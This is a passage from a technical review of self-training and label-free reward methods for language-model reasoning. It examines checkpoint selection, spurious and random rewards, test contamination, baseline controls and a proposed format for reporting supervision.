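| PRPN | 42.4 | 44.6 | 44.7 | 44.9 |
| Compound PCFG | 39.2 | 39.2 | 39.2 | 39.2 |
| Supervised parser | n/a | 42.1 | 55.5 | 81.2 |
| Supervised, with extra generated data and self-training | n/a | 53.4 | 61.2 | 85.1 |

Using fifteen labels for selection raised ON-LSTM's score by 12.5 points and moved it from last to first among the unsupervised parsers, but added at most 2.2 points to the other three. The value of selection labels therefore depends heavily on the method. The ON-LSTM version that predicted words best was evidently not the one that parsed best. Similarly, the checkpoint with the highest self-assigned reward may not be the most accurate.

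With 55 labels, the supervised parser beat all four unsupervised ones, and with extra generated data and self-training it needed only 15 to do so. Shi and colleagues conclude that researchers should either select models without labels, or use as few labels as possible and compare the result with a model trained on those same labels. They also caution that an unsupervised parser may produce sensible phrases that don't follow the annotators' conventions. Some of the benefit of tuning could come from matching those conventions.

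In *True Few-Shot Learning with Language Models*, Perez, Kiela and Cho (2021) examined claims that a language model can learn a task from a few examples. Earlier papers had often used many more labelled examples to choose the wording of the prompt. To measure the effect, the researchers tested nine models on 41 kinds of fact, such as people's birthplaces, with five examples and an average of 12 candidate prompts for each kind.

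They then chose prompts using only the five examples. One method was cross-validation, which hides each example in turn and measures how well the model predicts it from the other four. The chosen prompts scored 5 to 7 points below the best ones and closed only 20% to 40% of the gap between an average prompt and the best. With the largest GPT-3 model, cross-validation found the best prompt 21% of the time, compared with 9% for a random choice. In about 27% of cases, the chosen prompt's accuracy was around 13% lower than an average prompt's.

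Some of the gap to the best prompt is probably luck, since the same test examples were apparently used both to identify that prompt and to measure its accuracy. The problem also affected tuning. When Perez and colleagues used no extra labels to tune ADAPET, a method that trains a model on a few examples, its performance fell by 2% to 10% across eight tasks.

### How self-training papers choose

The table covers five self-training methods from the earlier sections.

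| Method | Checkpoint behind the reported result | How the researchers chose settings |
|---|---|---|
| TTRL | A fixed number of passes for each benchmark; exact checkpoint not stated | Temperature depends on the type of model; AIME 2024 runs show settings that failed |
| SRT | Peak accuracy on the test sets; one experiment stops with a small labelled set | Not stated in the main text |
| M-GRPO | Last checkpoint; both best and last for its rival, SRT | Not stated in the main text |
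| RESTRAIN | Not stated; training lasts 20 passes | Not stated; alternatives compared on the six test benchmarks |
| TTPO | Best of the checkpoints saved every 25 steps, up to step 100 | Shared settings from an earlier method; one weight set to balance two parts of the update |

Other papers also differ in which checkpoint's score they report. *Self-Questioning Language Models* reports each run's best test accuracy, while Wang, Wang and colleagues use the last checkpoint. Sick and colleagues give the score after seven rounds as their main MMLU result, which is higher than their score after 20. These differences make gains hard to compare across papers, even when the model and benchmark are the same.

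Wang and colleagues say that TTPO works "without any labels". Its reward uses none, but they report results from the best of about four checkpoints, and that choice uses about two bits of information from labels. In the test-time experiments, they choose the checkpoint using the answers to the same problems that the model trains on. They also report the best checkpoint for TTRL, from a run of 500 steps, so the comparison between the two methods is more reliable than either method's gain over the starting model.

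The choice of settings can matter as much as the choice of checkpoint. In the RESTRAIN experiments, Yu and colleagues varied three parameters one at a time, testing 15 different settings in all. Average accuracy was 51.0% with the setting behind their main result and at most 44.0% with any other. Only three of the other 14 settings beat plain majority vote, which scored 42.2%. The main setting applied the penalty for low agreement below three matching votes. Changing that threshold to two lowered the average to 42.5%, and changing it to five lowered it to 43.0%.

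Picking one of 15 settings takes less than four bits of information from the labels, but a developer without labels would have had little reason to pick the right one. RESTRAIN also beat majority vote on a set of synthetic problems, by 49.5% to 41.8%, and with a second model, by 35.8% to 30.6%. Yu and colleagues do not say whether they kept the same settings in those runs. If they did, tuning on the first set of results can't explain the gains.

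Good settings for one reward may also be wrong for another. When He and colleagues tuned five intrinsic rewards, a sampling temperature of 1.2 delayed collapse for token entropy, average log-probability and the probability of the whole response. Self-certainty did better at 1.0. For majority vote, 1.2 kept training stable for longer but lowered peak accuracy. The number of problems per update mattered even more. With majority vote, training collapsed within 20 steps when they split each batch of 64 problems into single-problem updates, and it was most stable with one update per batch. They judged these settings partly by accuracy on problems with known answers.

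Some bad settings can be recognised without knowing the correct answers. Zuo and colleagues show two TTRL runs on AIME 2024 that failed, one because of an unsuitable temperature and the other because of batch size. In both, entropy stayed high instead of falling. They also say that entropy, the majority-vote reward and the share of rollouts that give the most common answer help them choose a checkpoint, but they give no rule for making that choice.

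### A small labelled set for stopping

Shafayat and colleagues openly used labels to decide when to stop SRT. They held out 1% of DAPO, or about 174 problems, and stopped training when accuracy on those problems peaked. Accuracy on the other test sets was close to its best at that point. Accuracy peaked at nearly the same step on every held-out set, so the labelled problems did not have to come from the target test. However, all of these sets contained competition maths, and accuracy on another kind of task could peak at a different step.

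A set of this size is enough to avoid choosing a much worse checkpoint. If a checkpoint's true accuracy is 45%, its score on 174 problems with one rollout each will typically be within about 4 points of that. That is easily enough to distinguish it from a checkpoint at 12%, but not from one at 43%.

The parsing results raise the question of what the model would gain from training on those labels instead. In *TRAPO*, training on 1,000 labelled problems alone gave slightly higher accuracy than training on 45,000 unlabelled problems with the best intrinsic reward. This is only a rough comparison, because *TRAPO* used almost six times as many labels as the SRT experiment, and it does not settle which use of 174 labels is better.

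### The Model Collapse Step

He et al. measure how long a model trains before it collapses. They define the Model Collapse Step as the training step at which reward accuracy falls below 1% in a majority-vote run. A model that collapses later should gain more from ordinary reinforcement learning with correct answers, so a developer could use short runs to choose a starting model.

The evidence comes from the earlier comparison of seven models from the OLMo, Llama and Qwen families, with gains measured on AIME 2024. Under settings that speed up collapse, the models collapsed between steps 14 and 195. The seven short runs used about 1.19 billion tokens in total, compared with 6.66 billion for full training with correct answers. The measure predicted gains at least as well as the difference between pass@256 and pass@1, although seven models are a small sample.

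The paper states that the Model Collapse Step requires no correct answers, and its cost table repeats this. The appendix contradicts this. Its formula for reward accuracy compares every majority-vote reward with the reward under the known correct answer, so measuring when training collapses requires labels even though the training itself does not.

A modest labelled sample would probably be enough to show reward accuracy dropping from a high value to almost zero, so the method may still save many labels. But the 1% threshold can also miss a collapse. If a collapsed model gives every problem the same answer, and that answer is correct for 2% of them, reward accuracy can't fall below 2%.

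A version without labels might use the step at which the rollouts reach full agreement. In the Qwen2.5-1.5B run, this was about step 180, close to when reward accuracy reached almost zero. Researchers would have to show that both versions rank the models in the same order. The version without labels could fail for a model whose rollouts agree because it has learned to solve the problems.

The measure is also a poor stopping rule, even with labels, because reward accuracy falls below 1% only when the collapse is almost complete. He et al. suggest using short runs to calibrate early stopping, but a developer would still need to know how long before the collapse to stop.

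### Stopping without labels

Stopping after a fixed number of steps is the simplest rule that needs no labels during a run, but the right number varies widely. SRT peaked after about 400 to 600 steps on DAPO, whereas majority vote in the RESTRAIN experiments collapsed after about 50. A developer can choose the number from earlier labelled runs, but the new run then depends on those labels. A fixed number of steps is safer for test-time training on a small benchmark. When Shafayat and colleagues trained on AIME 2024, the rollouts soon agreed on almost every problem, so further training could change little.

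Another option is to watch for a jump in the self-assigned reward, like the one in the SRT run on DAPO, and return to a checkpoint saved before it. This method would miss the gradual decline that He and colleagues saw with majority vote, and it could also lead a developer to stop a healthy run. When He and colleagues trained on only 32 problems, the majority-vote reward quickly approached its maximum while the model remained accurate.

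The usual KL penalty, one of two ways to limit KL divergence, does not end training. He et al. found that a penalty with β = 0.005 delayed collapse under majority vote by only about 40 steps and made training more variable. They suggest that the reward and the penalty pull in opposite directions without settling into a balance.

A strict limit would end the run once the divergence passed a chosen value. In the comparison of training sets, the divergence ended at 0.057 in the stable run, which used 32 problems, and at about twice that in the run that collapsed, which used 512. A limit of 0.08 would have separated the two, but choosing it requires knowing which run failed, so it also depends on labels, and it may not suit another model. Successful learning also moves a model away from its starting point, so a low limit could stop a run while the model is still improving.

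A fair test of any such rule would set the threshold using some labelled runs, apply it unchanged to new models and problems, and compare the chosen checkpoints with the best ones. Setting the threshold would still require labels, but applying it to a new run would not.

Researchers can also try to make the stopping point matter less by training on easier problems. Shafayat and colleagues trained SRT on the easiest third of DAPO, selected either by the starting model's pass rate, which requires correct answers, or by the share of rollouts that gave the most common answer, which does not. Neither version showed reward hacking during three passes, or about 1,090 steps at the usual batch size, and both reached accuracy comparable to training with correct answers on all of DAPO. In this experiment, selecting problems without labels worked about as well as selecting them with labels.

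They also stabilised training by computing the majority answers once, with the starting model, and keeping them fixed. The earlier run in which He and colleagues fixed the votes collapsed completely, but it also reused the same rollouts, whereas SRT sampled new ones.

Neither remedy did nearly as well when Yu and colleagues tried them on Qwen3-4B-Base. Average accuracy was 42.8% with easy problems and 43.1% with fixed majority answers, compared with 42.2% for plain majority vote and 51.4% for training with correct answers.

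## Controls and a format for reporting supervision

Accuracy can rise during self-training even if the reward carries no information about which answers are right. Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) showed this in *Spurious Rewards* by training Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO under five different rewards. The model started at 49.4% on MATH-500 and trained for 300 steps.

| Reward | What earns a 1 | Gain on MATH-500 (points) |
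|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | The right final answer | 29.1 |
| Majority vote | The most common of 64 answers from the untrained model | 27.1 |
| Wrong answers | The most common answer, on problems where it is wrong | 24.1 |
| Random | A coin toss | 21.4 |
| Format | Any final answer in a box | 13.8 |

Two general-purpose Qwen2.5 models also improved clearly with all four non-random rewards. But OLMo and Llama models gained little from the random and wrong rewards, and some got worse. Shao and colleagues also ran TTRL, the test-time version of majority vote, on ten models. The Qwen models improved strongly, but the others often did not improve.

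The advantage of rewarding correct answers was clearer on AIME 2025, whose problems are newer than all the models in the study. There the other rewards changed Qwen2.5-Math-7B's accuracy by −0.4 to +4.5 points, or at most about one and a half of the 30 problems.

### Why a random reward can help

Part of the explanation is that Qwen2.5-Math-7B already wrote Python code in about 65% of its MATH-500 solutions, although it could not run the code and had to predict the output. These solutions were right 60.9% of the time, compared with 28.0% for the rest. (The paper also prints 35.0% for the rest, but only 28.0% fits the overall accuracy of 49.4%.) Training with random rewards raised the share of solutions with code to about 95%.

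Shao and colleagues then produced the same habit without training by making every solution begin with "Let's solve this using Python", and accuracy rose to 64.4%. The same opening lowered Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct from 36.8% to 15.2%, because writing code did not help that model. But the habit is only part of the explanation, since rewarding wrong answers still raised accuracy on MATH-500 when the researchers gave no reward to solutions containing Python.

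It is less clear why random rewards strengthen a habit at all. With GRPO, a random reward gives every rollout an expected advantage of zero, so the updates should cancel out on average. Shao and colleagues attribute the effect to clipping. Once a token's probability has risen by more than 20% since sampling, clipping blocks updates that would raise it further but not updates that would lower it, so the average push is downwards. Once it has fallen by more than 20%, the average push is upwards. These limits are 0.4 and 0.6 for a token that starts at probability 0.5, and 0.68 and 1.02 for one that starts at 0.85. A probability can't exceed 1, so clipping can only push the likelier token upwards on average. In their runs without clipping, random rewards sometimes raised accuracy and sometimes lowered it.

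Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, dispute this. They derive bounds on the clipping effect and conclude that it is too small to be a useful learning signal. They also report gains from random rewards in Llama and QwQ models. They argue that a more accurate model produces fewer wrong rollouts, so random rewards reinforce fewer mistakes. This explains why random rewards would do less harm to a strong model better than it explains why they improve the model.

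### Memorised problems

A third explanation is that the model had seen the test problems during pretraining. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested this by giving models the first 60% of each problem and checking whether they could complete it word for word. The table gives the percentage of exact completions.

| Problems | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
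| MATH-500 | 54.6 | 3.8 |
| AMC | 42.2 | 0.0 |
| AIME 2024 | 20.0 | 0.0 |
| AIME 2025 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| LiveMathBench, May 2025 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

Qwen2.5-Math-7B also answered 53.6% of the MATH-500 problems correctly when given only this first part, compared with 2.0% on the newer LiveMathBench.

Wu and colleagues then generated five- and ten-step arithmetic problems that no model could have memorised. Qwen2.5-Math-7B improved steadily when the reward depended on the correct result. Random rewards made training unstable and brought no reliable gain. The researchers conclude that contamination is the main reason random rewards seem to work. Their comparison is not entirely even, because the correct-answer reward gave partial credit for close results, while the random one was all or nothing.

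*Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) supports the same explanation by linking the gains to particular layers of the model that activate memorised answers. But it treats questions that the model got wrong before training and right afterwards as leaked, so it can't show how much of the gain came from leakage.

More recent evidence suggests that memorised test problems are not the only cause of gains from random rewards. In *Probe with Participation Trophies*, Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained successive checkpoints of OLMo-2-7B on newly generated school arithmetic problems. At the end of ordinary pretraining, the model scored 2.5%. Training with correct answers added 79.5 points on average, and random rewards added 4.3. The next checkpoint, which had seen another 5 billion tokens of more carefully selected text, started at 13.5%, and random rewards added 26.8 points on average. The model can't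 have memorised these problems, but the selected text may have taught it how to solve similar ones.

The model could improve even when trained without real problems. Mao and colleagues replaced each question with random tokens but kept the instruction to solve a maths problem and show the reasoning. In the best of 32 runs with random rewards, the model's score on real problems rose from 20.5% to 68.5%. When they removed the instruction as well, no run exceeded 23%.

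The results varied widely between runs. Of eight runs from the checkpoint with the 26.8-point average gain, four ended between 59.0% and 77.5% and account for most of that gain. Across twelve checkpoints from the same stage, the average effect of random rewards ranged from −11.8 to +26.8 points. This variation may explain some of the disagreement between studies. Gupta and Joshi (2026) still regard the cause as an open question in *Checking the Checkers*, their survey of 58 studies on errors in automatic rewards.

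### Understated starting scores

A gain can also look too large because the reported starting score is too low. In 2025, Chandak, Goel and Prabhu examined seven widely read papers on reinforcement learning for reasoning, including *Spurious Rewards* and three papers on confidence rewards. They compared the starting scores in these papers with Qwen's official figures or with standardised evaluations of the same models. Most of the papers reported starting scores that were much too low. In several cases, the score reported for the trained model was lower than the starting model's score under a proper evaluation.

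The usual causes were unsuitable prompts, poor answer extraction, the wrong sampling temperature and a low limit on response length. Some of the official scores came from prompts with worked examples, which the papers did not use. Chandak and colleagues accept that this comparison is not fully fair, but argue that training should at least beat an alternative that takes so little compute.

Wu and colleagues found that Qwen's chat template, the standard wrapper around a user's message, greatly lowers the accuracy of Qwen's base models, which were never trained on it. Much of Qwen2.5-Math-7B's apparent gain on MATH-500 from reinforcement learning only restored the accuracy it had without the template. *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts*, a post that accompanies the work of Shao and colleagues, reports that a prompt of irrelevant placeholder text raised the same model's MATH-500 score by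 19.4 points.

### Seven controls

Each of these findings suggests that something other than the self-assigned reward could explain a gain. A control tests this by removing the part of the method that is supposed to cause the gain and checking whether the gain still appears.

| Control | Explanation it tests |
|---|---|
| Untrained model with its best prompt, settings and answer extraction | Training only fixed a poor evaluation |
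| Majority vote of the untrained model | Training only achieved in one attempt what voting already achieved |
| Format-only reward | The model only learned to present its answers correctly |
| Random reward, in several runs | Any update would have strengthened the same habits |
| Correct-answer reward | The problems or settings limited how much the model could learn |
| Models from several families | The gain depends on one developer's pretraining |
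| Problems newer than the model | The model remembered the test |

*Spurious Rewards* shows how much these comparisons can change a result. Majority vote raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B from 49.4% to 76.5%, a gain of 27.1 points over the starting score. The gain was only 12.1 points over the untrained model with the Python opening, and 5.7 points over training with random rewards, which is the most that can be confidently attributed to the votes.

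The untrained model's majority vote is often the hardest control to beat. On GSM8K, for example, Huang and colleagues trained PaLM on its own majority answers, and the trained model with one rollout scored slightly lower than the untrained model with a majority vote. Training reduced the compute needed per question but did not raise accuracy above the vote's.

A random reward is a fair control only if it causes about as much training as the reward being tested. Tossing a coin for each rollout almost always creates differences in reward, even on problems where all the rollouts agree and majority vote would cause no update. Shuffling the majority-vote rewards within each problem avoids this. In the running example, four of the ten rollouts would still earn 1, with the same advantages of +1.22 and −0.82, but the four would be chosen at random. *Beyond Binary Verifiable Rewards* (2026) adds a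 self-assigned reward to the results of program tests when training programming agents. Its control similarly uses random additions in the same range. The agents solved 31.0% of tasks with the tests alone, 30.9% with random additions and 33.2% with self-assigned rewards, so the extra training signal explains none of the gain.

One run of the random control is not enough. At the checkpoint where half the runs improved greatly, a researcher with a single run would have missed the effect about half the time. Reporting only the best run exaggerates the effect. In another experiment by Mao and colleagues, 16 runs that all started at 13.5% gained 4.5 points on average, but the best ended at 80.0%.

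Choosing that best run also requires correct answers. Mao and colleagues prove that random rewards carry no information about correctness, but such information still enters the training run if someone uses correct answers to select the run or decide when to stop it.

Studies most often lack the last two controls. Of the 46 studies in Gupta and Joshi's survey that train a model, 44 use a Qwen model. New problems also soon stop being fair tests for newer models. AIME 2025 is a fair test for Qwen2.5-Math-7B, but not for a model whose pretraining data include web pages from later in 2025.

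The seven controls cover the reward and the evaluation. If labels enter before or during the loop, researchers also need the four-way comparison of the labelled stage and the loop.

### Existing formats

Controls can separate causes only if readers know what went into a run. *Supervision Levels Scale (SLS)* (Damen and Wray, 2020) proposes a short code for reporting this in computer vision. The code has three scores, each from 0 to 5, for pretraining, training labels and the amount of training data. A model trained from scratch on a full set of ordinary labels is SLS-0-3-3. One that uses private pretraining data, incomplete labels and a few examples per class is SLS-5-2-1.

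The code fits in one column of a results table, but readers learn little from it about self-trained language models. Pretraining on private data always scores 5, so every Qwen or Llama model gets the same first digit. SRT, which trains on majority votes, would score about SLS-5-0-3, and so would the same run with random rewards. The scale also can't show whether rewards came from Python or Lean. Damen and Wray admit that it cannot correctly represent semi-supervised methods, because it assumes that all the training data have the same kind of label. It therefore doesn't work for TraPO, which mixes problems with and without known answers.

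Lao proposes a checklist for vision papers with six items, which authors answer in words:

- whether the method uses a pretrained model, which one, and roughly how much computing power its training took;
- whether the pretrained parts stay fixed or change;
- what the pretraining data were, whether they are public, and how far they overlap with the task;
- how people chose and filtered the data;
- which changes to an image the method treats as irrelevant, and where that assumption fails;
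- whether anyone tuned the pretraining on the evaluation data.

Most items on the list transfer well to language models. The fifth, for instance, becomes a question about which answers count as equal and whether a rephrased problem still has the same answer. But the list does not cover where a reward comes from or who chose the checkpoint.

Artetxe and colleagues are stricter about tuning. They ask researchers in unsupervised translation to state every signal and assumption a method uses, to report how they validated it, and to take both into account when comparing methods. They think developing a method without any translated text is unrealistic, so they advise researchers to limit that text's influence by developing the method on one pair of languages, testing it on others, and never tuning on the test set. For self-training, this would mean using labels to choose settings and a stopping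 rule on one model and dataset, then applying them unchanged to others.

Gupta and Joshi offer the most recent protocol for reporting experiments with automatic rewards. They ask for random and format-only baselines, several model families, new problems, and results for both the best and the final checkpoint. For label-free rewards, they also ask for the accuracy of both the rewards and the pseudo-labels. At the start of one majority-vote run, only 37% of the pseudo-labels were correct, but 92% of the rewards were.

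The protocol also calls for results by problem, since averages can hide losses. In one surveyed study, models stopped solving 21.6% of the problems and learned to solve only 0.7%, while pass@1 stayed level or rose. Unlike Lao's checklist, the protocol does not cover who supplied the problems or what earlier training the model had received.

### A statement by stage

Together, these formats cover most of the ways supervision can enter. The following statement combines them, but it is new and not an established standard. It follows a model from pretraining to evaluation, so authors can fill it in without first agreeing on a definition of supervision.

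| Stage | What authors should state |
|---|---|
| Pretraining and earlier post-training | Exact starting model; whether its data are public; known instruction tuning, distillation or reinforcement learning; any test for memorised problems |
| Source of problems | Who or what wrote them; how people filtered them; whether the filter used correct answers |
| Prompts and answer extraction | Worked examples, topics and instructions; which answers count as equal |
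| Reward | What earns a reward; any checker or second model, and what trained it |
| Labels before or during the loop | Number, source and use of the labels; whether they stay in training |
| Tuning and stopping | What the researchers compared, on which data, and how they chose the checkpoint |
| Evaluation | Best and final results; number of runs; which of the seven controls the study includes |

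The next table fills in the statement for three methods from earlier sections. It covers each method's main experiments.

| Stage | SRT | TraPO | Absolute Zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining and earlier post-training | Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a base model with extra maths pretraining on private data | The same model | Qwen2.5 base models, including a version for programming, with private pretraining data |
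| Source of problems | Existing sets: MATH, past AIME papers or DAPO | Existing maths problems | The model, within three types of task designed by people |
| Prompts and answer extraction | A program compares final answers | A program compares final answers | A prompt for each type of task; one example program; Python compares results |
| Reward | Agreement with the majority of 32 rollouts | Correct answers for labelled problems, majority vote for selected unlabelled ones | Python's result for solutions; the solver's failure rate for new tasks |
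| Labels before or during the loop | None in the main runs; one variant uses correct answers to pick easy problems | 1,000 or 4,000 correct answers, used from the warm-up to the end | No stored answers; Python supplies them during training |
| Tuning and stopping | Settings: not stated in the main text. Peak accuracy on the test sets; one experiment stops with about 174 labelled problems | Five warm-up passes; the paper compares other lengths by test accuracy | Choice of checkpoint: not stated in the main text |
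| Evaluation | AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and AMC; a run with correct answers | Six maths benchmarks; runs with correct answers; a Llama model | Programming and maths; models trained on curated problems; a Llama model |

The statement makes some weaknesses easier to see. For example, SRT's test sets include AMC and AIME 2024, and Qwen2.5-Math-7B can complete many of those problems from memory. On such problems, a random reward can also work almost as well as a reward for correct answers. SRT's match with training on correct answers is therefore weak evidence that the majority votes were a good substitute.

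For TraPO, the tuning entry gives some reassurance. The main result does not come from the warm-up length with the best test score.

Many papers would describe both *Absolute Zero* and SRT as label-free, but the reward entries show that only *Absolute Zero* has an outside check.

### Objections to fuller reporting

Lao argues that strong results may not carry over to other data or settings, and that stated assumptions help people predict where a method will fail. The experiments with random rewards support this. A developer who read only that majority vote added 27 points to Qwen2.5-Math-7B might expect a similar gain from a Llama model, and would probably be disappointed. Some researchers may still object that only performance matters. This is largely true for someone who uses a finished model, because its training history makes little difference if it does well on that person's own tasks.

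The controls would burden authors more than the statement would. Authors already know most of the statement's entries, and Lao suggests a short standard item similar to existing reports of computing power. The controls, however, require extra training runs. If each run took about 11 hours, like the unlabelled runs in *TRAPO*, three runs each of a random and a format-only control would add about 66 hours. A reasonable compromise is to require the statement from every paper, and the full controls for at least one model when authors claim that the reward caused the gain. Evaluating the untrained model properly takes far less compute than training, so authors have little reason to omit it.

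The third objection is that authors can't disclose pretraining data they have never seen. They can still write "not public", so readers know that they can't rule out memorised problems. They can also ask the model to complete partial problems, as Wu and colleagues did. A high score is strong evidence of contamination, but a model with a low score may still have learned from a translation or a reworded solution. Newly generated problems avoid that difficulty, and researchers can search the data directly when it is public, as it is for OLMo.

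### More accurate wording

Many claims about self-training need only a few more words to become accurate. The right-hand column uses results from earlier sections.

| Common claim | More accurate wording |
|---|---|
| "Works without any labels" (TTPO) | The training reward used no correct answers, but correct answers decided which checkpoint to report. |
| "Matches supervised training" (SRT) | Peak accuracy matched training with correct answers on two training sets. On the third it was lower, and it later collapsed. |
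| "Needs only 1,000 labels" (TraPO) | Training on 1,000 labelled problems gave 39.4%, and adding 3,000 unlabelled ones gave 42.6%. |
| "Uses zero data" (Absolute Zero) | The model wrote its own tasks and Python checked the answers. People designed the types of task, and the starting model had learned from human text. |
| "Learns to reason from its own votes" (majority vote on Qwen2.5-Math-7B) | Majority vote added 27.1 points on MATH-500, and random rewards added 21.4. |
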